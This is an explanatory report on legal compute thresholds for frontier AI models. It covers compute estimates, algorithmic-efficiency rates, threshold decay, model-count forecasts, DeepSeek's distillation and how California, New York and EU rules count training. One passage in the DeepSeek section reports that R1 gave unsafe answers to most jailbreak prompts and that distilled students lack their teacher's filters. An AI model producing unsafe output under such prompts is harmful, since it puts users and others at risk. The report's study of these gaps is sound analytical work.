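Many outsiders had assumed that the leading models of 2026 took about 10^27 operations. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, has a typical calculation for Mythos and one other leading model. It starts from 300 megawatts of electricity, enough to run about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so together they perform 4 × 10^20. A three-month training run at 40 per cent of full speed gives

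4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

The same chips would pass 10^26 in about a week. The calculation shows how much computing a company's chips could have done, but not how much of that capacity the company used for one model. The result also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so guessing the wrong format makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

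Anthropic had itself encouraged high expectations. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted in March of that year, the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of large models, then guessed 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, and labelled the figure speculative. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and lowered the estimate after McCandlish's statement.

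Lack of money doesn't explain the smaller totals. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, which is 0.7 per cent of that spending. The rest pays for serving customers, research experiments and unreleased models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* assumes that only 40 per cent of the industry's AI computing in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models for release.

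The 10^27 figure may still be right for Mythos, but the disclosure refutes the wider assumption that a model needs that much training compute to compete at the frontier.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency also picks up improvements in training data. Researchers estimate its yearly gain in four main ways.

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance, find the successive models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and calculate how fast the compute requirement fell. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, does this for models from 2023 to 2025. But each trend rests on only a few models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, gives an absurd example. GPT-5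 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If algorithmic progress explained the whole difference, it would be a fivefold gain in a month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year. More likely, one company was already more efficient than the other.

A second approach fits a statistical model to data on many AI models, relating their performance to compute and release date. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models from 2012 to 2023. Statistical models of this kind usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a critic of Ho's work, has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower than one of these estimates.

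Prices offer a third way to estimate efficiency gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with leading models has been falling five- to tenfold a year. To estimate how much of this comes from efficiency, it looks only at open models, which reduces the influence of competition on prices, and removes the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware. This estimate is based on the cost of running models, so it is weaker evidence about the cost of training them.

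Researchers can also experiment by removing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more compute the older method needs, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* later estimated the gain with model size and data held fixed.

| Source | Evidence | Estimated gain per year |
|---|---|---|
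| Gundlach | Data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI | Statistical model, 2012 to 2023, pretraining only | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models, less hardware savings | 3-fold |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement in 2026, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
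| MIRI | Lines through the most efficient models, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold; 20-fold expected for the next year (2 to 200) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025. The higher estimates come from newer data and include some post-training, so part of the spread may reflect a real acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. That fits with faster efficiency gains, though larger training runs also lower the loss.

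The estimates also measure different things. MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress, in which a developer reaches a level that someone else has already reached, from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress matters more for a fixed threshold, because once one company has shown that a dangerous ability is possible, the threshold fails when a second company can reproduce it with compute below the threshold, whether it invents a new method, copies one or learns from the first company's model.

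McCandlish's statement allows a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Any Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have outperformed it, and some did so with less than 10^26. That is a reduction in compute of at least 4.6-fold within 22 months, or at least 2.3-fold a year. But this comparison has the same flaw as the one between GPT-5 and Grok 4. If xAI was already less efficient than Anthropic in 2025, some of the gain reflects that difference rather than progress since then.

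### Gains that appear only at large scale

Using a single yearly rate means assuming that a new method helps large and small developers equally. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by writing the gain as a function of compute. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C / f(C). The new method reduces everyone's compute by the same factor if f(C) is constant, but helps the largest developers most if f(C) rises with C.

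Researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. They trained small versions of both, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and recorded how much compute each needed to reach a given loss. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute for a fairly easy target and 29 times less for a harder one. Its advantage grew with scale, reaching 352-fold when the researchers extended the two curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute of a typical notable model of 2023.

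A second change also depended on scale. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting the balance gave a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. The other innovations the researchers examined, such as better ways of encoding the position of a word, together gave about 2.6-fold. Multiplying the three gains gives a total of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

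Small developers gained much less from better algorithms. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the researchers estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. The experiments also showed that the gains from different innovations overlap. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement at small scale, but combining all the changes produced a 7.9-fold improvement.

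Old baselines can exaggerate recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that use only part of their parameters at a time, each trained with more compute than the last. The series appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with the LSTM, an older architecture that falls further behind as training runs grow. But it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the yearly gain over that baseline is zero. A legislator who wants to know how fast a threshold will go out of date needs the gain over current methods, and some published rates use a baseline that serious developers stopped training years ago.

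These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, the 2023 figure is for more than 100,000 times that much compute, and the legal thresholds are another thousand to ten thousand times higher. The work also covers nothing after 2023 and includes no experiments on training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the recent gains. The results are good evidence that scale matters, but weak evidence for any particular rate at 10^25 operations.

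The difference between developers also affects how companies measure their own progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about threefold. Had it kept its budget at 10^25, the new methods might have given only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the first kind of calculation, in which the training budget grows. A developer whose budget isn't growing should expect smaller gains.

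A start-up or university group therefore can't rely on published methods to reach the frontier with little compute. If the best improvements help mainly in large runs, the first developers to reach dangerous capabilities below a threshold will be companies that already train just under it. The 2026 evidence fits this, since the capable models below 10^26 operations came from a company with a computing budget of billions of dollars. That budget also covers the large experiments needed to discover which methods work at scale.

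This is fairly good news for a regulator, which can watch a handful of large companies more easily than thousands of small ones. But it depends on where the gains come from. Better training data may help small developers as much as large ones, and a small developer can also improve its model by training it on a stronger model's outputs.

### How fast a threshold decays

Suppose a capability takes C0 operations today and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes

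C(t) = C0 / g^t

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold set at the initial requirement, C0, is ten times too high after 1 / log10(g) years. The table applies this to a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations.

| Yearly gain, g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the threshold is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
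| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 1 year |

The threshold would become ten times too high in almost five years at Gundlach's low estimate of an annual factor of 1.6, or in about nine months at MIRI's estimate of 20.

President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure a little over three years before McCandlish's statement. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would fall below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 if efficiency has tripled each year since then, but not if it has only doubled. The dividing line is a 2.15-fold yearly gain, almost exactly the rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Researchers therefore cannot say with confidence whether cutting the threshold tenfold would restore its original aim.

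The formula is least reliable over long periods. It applies the same g every year, but if gains depend on scale, each new method will help less as the required compute shrinks. A tenfold yearly gain would reduce the compute needed to match a 10^26-operation model to 10^20 operations after six years, less than a single A100 chip can perform in a week. Ho finds rates like this hard to reconcile with the similar designs of models released six years apart. The last column of the table is more reliable than any projection for the 2030s.

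Compute thresholds also start to fail at different times for different capabilities. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since then have cut the compute needed to match it about threefold. Matching it would now take about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold, and another year of gains at any plausible rate would bring that figure below the threshold. If the worrying abilities first appear in models of Fable 5.0's size, the threshold is only now starting to miss them. It would have started missing abilities that first appeared in smaller models earlier.

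### Growing budgets and model counts

Growing spending on training, by contrast, brings more models above a fixed threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning, projects the industry's total AI computing, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year. It assigns part of the total to training and divides that part among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. It repeats the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table compares the median forecasts with the public counts and shows in brackets the range that contains 90 per cent of the runs.

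| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Public count, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's list, with its newest entries from mid-2025 | 33 | 2, one of them speculative |
| Forecast for the end of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Forecast for the end of 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases a separate projection on investment in the largest training run. It forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations at the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts agree closely, but both extend past trends in Epoch AI's database of notable models, so the agreement adds little confidence.

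The forecasts for 10^25 operations look reasonable so far. Epoch AI's list already had 33 models in mid-2025, and another 22 might have belonged on it. The list gives a minimum count because it leaves out unannounced models and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, though a law could count them separately.

The forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 operations now look high. They assume that the largest training runs keep growing as they did in the past, but one leading developer has said that most of its 2026 models stayed below the threshold. The lower end of the range has become more plausible, although the forecast of 24 could still be right if other companies trained more models above the threshold.

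The disclosure also casts doubt on the public counts. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from its test scores, based on older models with known totals. In trials on models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A developer with unusually efficient methods can get good scores with less compute, so this approach will overestimate its total. Epoch AI declined to estimate a figure for one recent Google model for this reason. Outsiders who count models above a threshold this way are partly measuring capability, and will tend to include capable models that were trained with less compute than the threshold.

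Many of the extra models will be unremarkable. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A company that trained a model of the same quality today with the same methods would pass the EU's threshold, but its model would be far behind the frontier. David Sacks warned in October 2026 that a 10^25 line in a draft federal bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kumar and Manning also forecast an increase, but their median for the whole world at the end of 2028 is 165 models, which hardly supports a claim as broad as his.

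Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest, it would cover about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a number a regulator could plan for. But the threshold would rise with training budgets. If the largest run of 2026 took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26 and would exclude most of that year's Claude models. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies seldom publish.

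### Both errors at once

If every developer had equally good methods, a fixed threshold could make only one kind of error at a time. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^25 operations and the threshold is 10^26. The threshold would miss dangerous models trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but it would cover no harmless general-purpose models, because all those above it would have the ability. If the ability took 3 × 10^26 operations instead, the threshold would cover some harmless models and miss no dangerous ones. As methods became more efficient, the error would change from covering harmless models to missing dangerous ones.

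Developers, however, need different amounts of compute to reach the same ability. Suppose one company reaches the dangerous ability with 3 × 10^25 operations, while a less efficient company needs 3 × 10^26. The first trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is dangerous, and the second trains one with 2 × 10^26, which is not. A threshold of 10^26 exempts the dangerous model and covers the harmless one. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 covers both, along with everything else the less efficient company trains between 10^25 and 10^26. Raising it above 2 × 10^26 exempts both. No single threshold can cover only the dangerous model, because it would have to be both below 5 × 10^25 and above 2 × 10^26.

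Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was trained with well over 10^26 operations, while some of the Claude models that overtook it were trained with fewer than 10^26, according to McCandlish. If both are right, a rule that uses this threshold to select the most capable models would include Grok-3 and leave out more capable Claude models. This does not show that any of these models is dangerous.

This is a problem for Heim and Koessler's reply to Hooker, which is that new techniques are available to every developer and so leave the ranking of models much the same. The reply holds if good methods spread quickly, but not while one company keeps its methods secret, or if the methods work only for companies that can afford very large runs. Legislators can correct for a general rise in efficiency by lowering the threshold, but no single threshold can correct for differences between companies. The companies'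 secrecy about training totals and methods hides how large those differences are.

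## DeepSeek, distilled models and reasoning models: capability the training count leaves out

Unlike Anthropic, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek publishes figures on how its models were trained. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that anyone can download, and reported how much text and chip time the training used. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. By DeepSeek's own measurements, V3 performed about as well as the leading general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and R1 performed about as well at mathematics as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. The training compute for both models was well below the California and EU thresholds.

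### The totals for V3 and R1

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6ND, with the active parameters as N, gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

V3's training compute is a third of the EU's threshold and about one-thirtieth of California's. A regulator who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 operations and place V3 above the EU's threshold.

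The chip time shows that the lower total, 3.3 × 10^24 operations, is right. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 built to satisfy American export rules. Each chip would then have performed about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly a sixth of the H100's top speed with 8-bit numbers, which is plausible for a large training run. The higher total would have required about three times the top speed. Outsiders can make this check only because DeepSeek published both sets of figures.

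To make R1, DeepSeek took the raw pretrained version of V3 and applied reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a reward, mainly for reaching the correct result. The training process then compares each answer's reward, r, with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

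If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each correct answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive A and less likely to produce the others, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics exam, compared with 39.2 per cent for V3. R1 also averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 on a 2025 paper that could not have been in its training data, compared with 3.3 for V3, so memorised questions do not explain the difference. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours on R1, including an experimental forerunner and the preparation of training examples, which is about 5 per cent of the chip time for V3. Even if the chips did as much arithmetic per hour as in pretraining, the total for R1, including V3's training,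 would be only about 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

### How DeepSeek distilled R1

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek used R1 to teach six smaller models in four steps:

1. It gave an intermediate version of R1 a large set of questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and collected several worked answers to each.
2. It threw out wrong answers and many that were hard to read, which left about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
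3. It took six open models from Alibaba and Meta, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters.
4. It trained each of them to predict the text of the examples token by token, going through the whole set two or three times.

Training the student models required the teacher's text but not its parameters. A company can therefore distil a rival's model if it can buy enough answers from it.

The examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, so three passes over them make 12.9 billion. Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 12.9 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 operations, or one four-thousandth of the EU's threshold. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, this would cost less than $2,000.

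For comparison, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
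| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on all three tests, and by 25.6 points in mathematics. The smallest distilled model outperformed GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse in science and programming. A small model's high score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it has the abilities that worry legislators.

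A much smaller set of examples can also have a large effect. *s1* (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 1,000 examples taken from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model scored 56.7 per cent on the same exam, almost ten points above the version DeepSeek trained without a teacher model.

### Does the teacher's training count?

The training total of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student depends on which computation the law counts. Alibaba, which pretrained the student, has said it trained this generation of models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which puts the student's own pretraining at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

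| Operations included | Total for the student |
|---|---|
| Distillation only | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Distillation and the student's own pretraining | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Both of these and all of R1's training | 7.1 × 10^24 |

All three totals are below 10^25, so even the broadest count would not bring the student model under either law. Which count is used matters more when the teacher model is larger.

California adds the compute used in post-training to the compute used to train "a preceding foundation model", which in the student's case is Alibaba's model. The student was trained on R1's text but has none of its parameters, so on the natural reading R1's training compute does not count, and the second row of the table applies. If a developer instead made a small model by removing parameters from a large one and retraining the rest, the large model would be the preceding model and all of its training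 compute would count. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore have very different compute totals under the law.

New York's legislature tried to cover distillation directly. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first passed, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The second covered any model distilled from one of those, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

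The second definition had several weaknesses:

- The teacher had to be a frontier model under the first definition, so R1's students would have been exempt.
- At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, nearly 3,000 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into the 32-billion-parameter student. The cost floor removed the cheap cases, which are the reason to worry about distillation.
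- The student had to be smaller than its teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student as large as its teacher did not count, and lawyers could have argued for years about what "similar" meant.
- The law's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled someone else's model would have owed the state nothing.

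The clause would mainly have applied to large laboratories that sell small models distilled from their own big ones. Covering them is still worthwhile, because a laboratory could otherwise keep a very large model for internal use and sell only the distilled models.

New York dropped its distillation clause before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment followed California's definition and removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law does not cover distilled models as such. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and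 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company does not become a frontier developer by using or building on someone else's model. If a company trains a student model on answers it has bought, only the student's own training compute counts.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined three earlier rules and found that none clearly deals with distillation. They thought SB 1047 might have covered some student models as "derivatives" of a covered model, but that seems doubtful because the bill defined derivatives as copies, and a student is not a copy of its teacher. The table adds the newer laws, including the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

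| Rule | Developer's own post-training | Teacher's training | Computation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, revoked | Unclear | Not counted | Not counted |
| EU AI Act | Counted, according to a recital | Not counted, though the recital includes generating training examples | Not counted |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations made a new covered model | Not counted | Not counted |
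| SB 53, California | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Not specified | Not counted, but the second definition covered some students | Not counted |
| RAISE Act, final text | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most of these laws count reinforcement learning, but they give each operation in it the same weight as one in pretraining. This can be misleading, because reinforcement learning roughly doubled R1's score in mathematics with 5 per cent more chip time.

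OpenAI had introduced the public to this kind of model with o1, released in preview in September 2024. For o3, released in April 2025, it said it had increased the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI has not published either total. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI could improve its models faster at the time by expanding post-training on a smaller model than by doing another very large pretraining run. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

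This problem may shrink. Epoch AI did not expect the decline in training compute to continue with GPT-6, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute once developers have scaled it up enough. That compute counts toward the legal total, but inference compute never does, however much of it people use.

A model can score higher by reasoning for longer, with no increase in its training compute. In one experiment, whenever the model from *s1* was about to stop reasoning, the researchers' software added the word "Wait", which made it continue. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 50 to 57 per cent, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). The exam has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to about two more correct answers.

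In a second example, DeepSeek had R1 attempt each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent. On a wider set of competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that is about 6.5 × 10^14 operations for one attempt and 4.2 × 10^16 for 64. The total for 64 attempts is roughly a hundred-millionth of the operations used to train R1.

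The same method did little for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. Extra inference compute therefore seems to help most after the right kind of post-training. If a law gives too little weight to post-training, regulators relying on it will also underestimate what a user can get from the finished model.

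*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that longer answers are not always better, and that the models tested did much worse on a newly released AIME than on older questions. But with a reliable way to pick out the best answer, scores could keep rising by a similar amount each time the computation was multiplied by the same factor. This makes hacking a greater concern than tasks whose results are hard to check, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked.

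Soon after the veto of SB 1047, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that the first two o1 models would probably have escaped the bill, which was meant for the next generation of frontier models. It also warns that developers may learn to spread one training run over many data centres. This would make a false compute total harder to detect, because no single cloud company would see the whole run, but it would not reduce the legal total, since the law counts operations wherever they happen.

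### Redrafting the count

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds but change what counts toward them. Each of their proposals depends on facts that a regulator would have to establish, often without the developer's help.

They would count fine-tuning operations only if these exceed 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law for pretraining, in which 14.4 per cent more compute lowers a model's loss by 2 per cent, about the smallest improvement that researchers can detect with confidence. They want to spare the many people who make small adjustments to open models. But the chip time for R1's reinforcement learning was well under 15 per cent of V3's, so their rule would have excluded the stage that made R1 a leading reasoning model. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because pretraining and fine-tuning use the same kinds of operations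 and the developer decides where to draw the line between them. California's rule avoids both problems by counting all the operations.

Their first proposal for distillation is to cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, whether or not the developer has released the teacher. A regulator could enforce this fairly well when one company owns both models, because the company's records would show the connection, although someone would have to check for unreleased models. When the teacher belongs to another company, the best evidence is that company's record of the answers it sold, but the buyer may have used several accounts. If the teacher is an open model, the student's developer can run it privately, so no other company has a record.

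The alternative is to lower the threshold tenfold for models made with the help of existing ones, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The regulator would not need to know the teacher's size, but the rule would have to define a distilled model. DeepSeek says it trained the raw version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If any amount of such text counts, the lower threshold would apply to almost every new model. The law could set a minimum amount, but *s1* shows that about 1,000 examples may be enough to matter. The factor of ten is also rough, since the compute savings that Pistillo and Villalobos cite range from about 2.5-fold to 50-fold.

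They propose a similarly lower threshold for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. This saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute, so they suggest 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 for such models in the United States. Again, the proof would be in the developer's files, and an outsider could hardly tell from the finished model whether it had been made this way.

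Their proposal for inference is the least workable. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and they would add the equivalent training compute to the legal total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally needs 10^11 for inference. If the developer raises this to 10^15, the model would count as having taken 10^26 operations to train. They describe the increase in inference compute as three factors of ten, but it is four.

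The larger difficulty is that the proposed rule applies to a whole request, while 10^11 operations produce roughly one token for a model of that size. An answer of 10,000 tokens would use about 10^15 operations, so if the rule were read literally, an ordinary model would exceed the threshold whenever it gave a long answer. A better definition could fix that, but the regulator would still have to know how people use the model. A company that runs its own model has this information, but nobody has it for a model that users run on their own machines.

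A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have adjusted to better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning without lawmakers having to change the number, but it would have given up much of the certainty that makes compute thresholds attractive. The legislature replaced it with a fixed number and a cost test.

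A narrow rule for companies that own both the teacher and student models is the easiest of these options to verify. New York's discarded clause would have come close to this rule if the legislature had removed the minimum cost and the requirement of similar capabilities.

### When the law covers the teacher

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that distillation needs a strong teacher, and that the law already covers the teacher if its training was large enough. Regulators would then learn of a dangerous ability in the teacher before any student acquired it. DeepSeek's results give this argument some support, since none of its six students matched R1 on AIME, GPQA Diamond or LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond present limits may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

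The argument fails for R1 because the teacher was also below both thresholds. It will also fail for any teacher that reaches a dangerous level of capability with unusually little compute. The Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations show that models below that level can be capable.

Distilled models, or students, may not always stay below their teachers in capability. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its students, but expected that doing so would improve them substantially. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment with game-playing agents in which a student that learned from several specialised teachers finished 42 per cent ahead of one trained from scratch. A company could likewise distil several models into one student and train it further, producing a combination of abilities that no single teacher had shown.

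A model can be unsafe even if the model it was distilled from is well regulated. DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts designed to defeat its safety training, and 85.9 per cent of R1's answers were unsafe. A separate filtering system reduced this to 4.3 per cent, but people who download R1 have no such system unless they build one. A model trained on a well-protected model's answers likewise comes without that model's filters. If the new model is below the threshold, the laws in California and New York do not cover it.

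The reply works best when the teacher is above the threshold, its developer is within the regulator's reach, and the same company controls the student. It is weakest when the teacher is an open model, since anyone can train a student from it without asking its developer.

### Open models in late 2026

The leading open model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In 2025 Moonshot reported that an earlier model, Kimi K2, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula puts K2's training compute at 3 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than V3's.

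A newer Moonshot model trained on 40 trillion tokens would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with about 42 billion active parameters, but would need about 417 billion to pass California's threshold of 10^26. K3.1 Pro could therefore be above or below the EU's threshold, but it is probably below California's unless Moonshot has moved far from the design of Kimi K2.

Moonshot also removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, and that the previous model scored 33 per cent. Removing the material made the model somewhat less dangerous but would hardly have changed the amount of compute used to train it.

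## The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold and the power to change it

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that number without a new law. California's legislature removed a similar power from SB 53 before passing it. The Commission can also apply the rules for models above the threshold to individual models below it, and a provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name) can argue that those rules should not apply to a model above it. This flexibility should make the EU's threshold the most likely of any compute threshold to keep up with the technology.

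### How the threshold entered the law

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI systems by what people used them for and had no compute threshold. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and the draft had no obvious place for a model that could do thousands of tasks. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, lawmakers responded by adding a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models, with training compute as the test for the riskiest ones. CERRE sees this as a significant departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on any particular technology. It also questions whether high training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for a model to be risky.

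France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models in November 2023. The political agreement the following month kept the rules but applied the strictest ones only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

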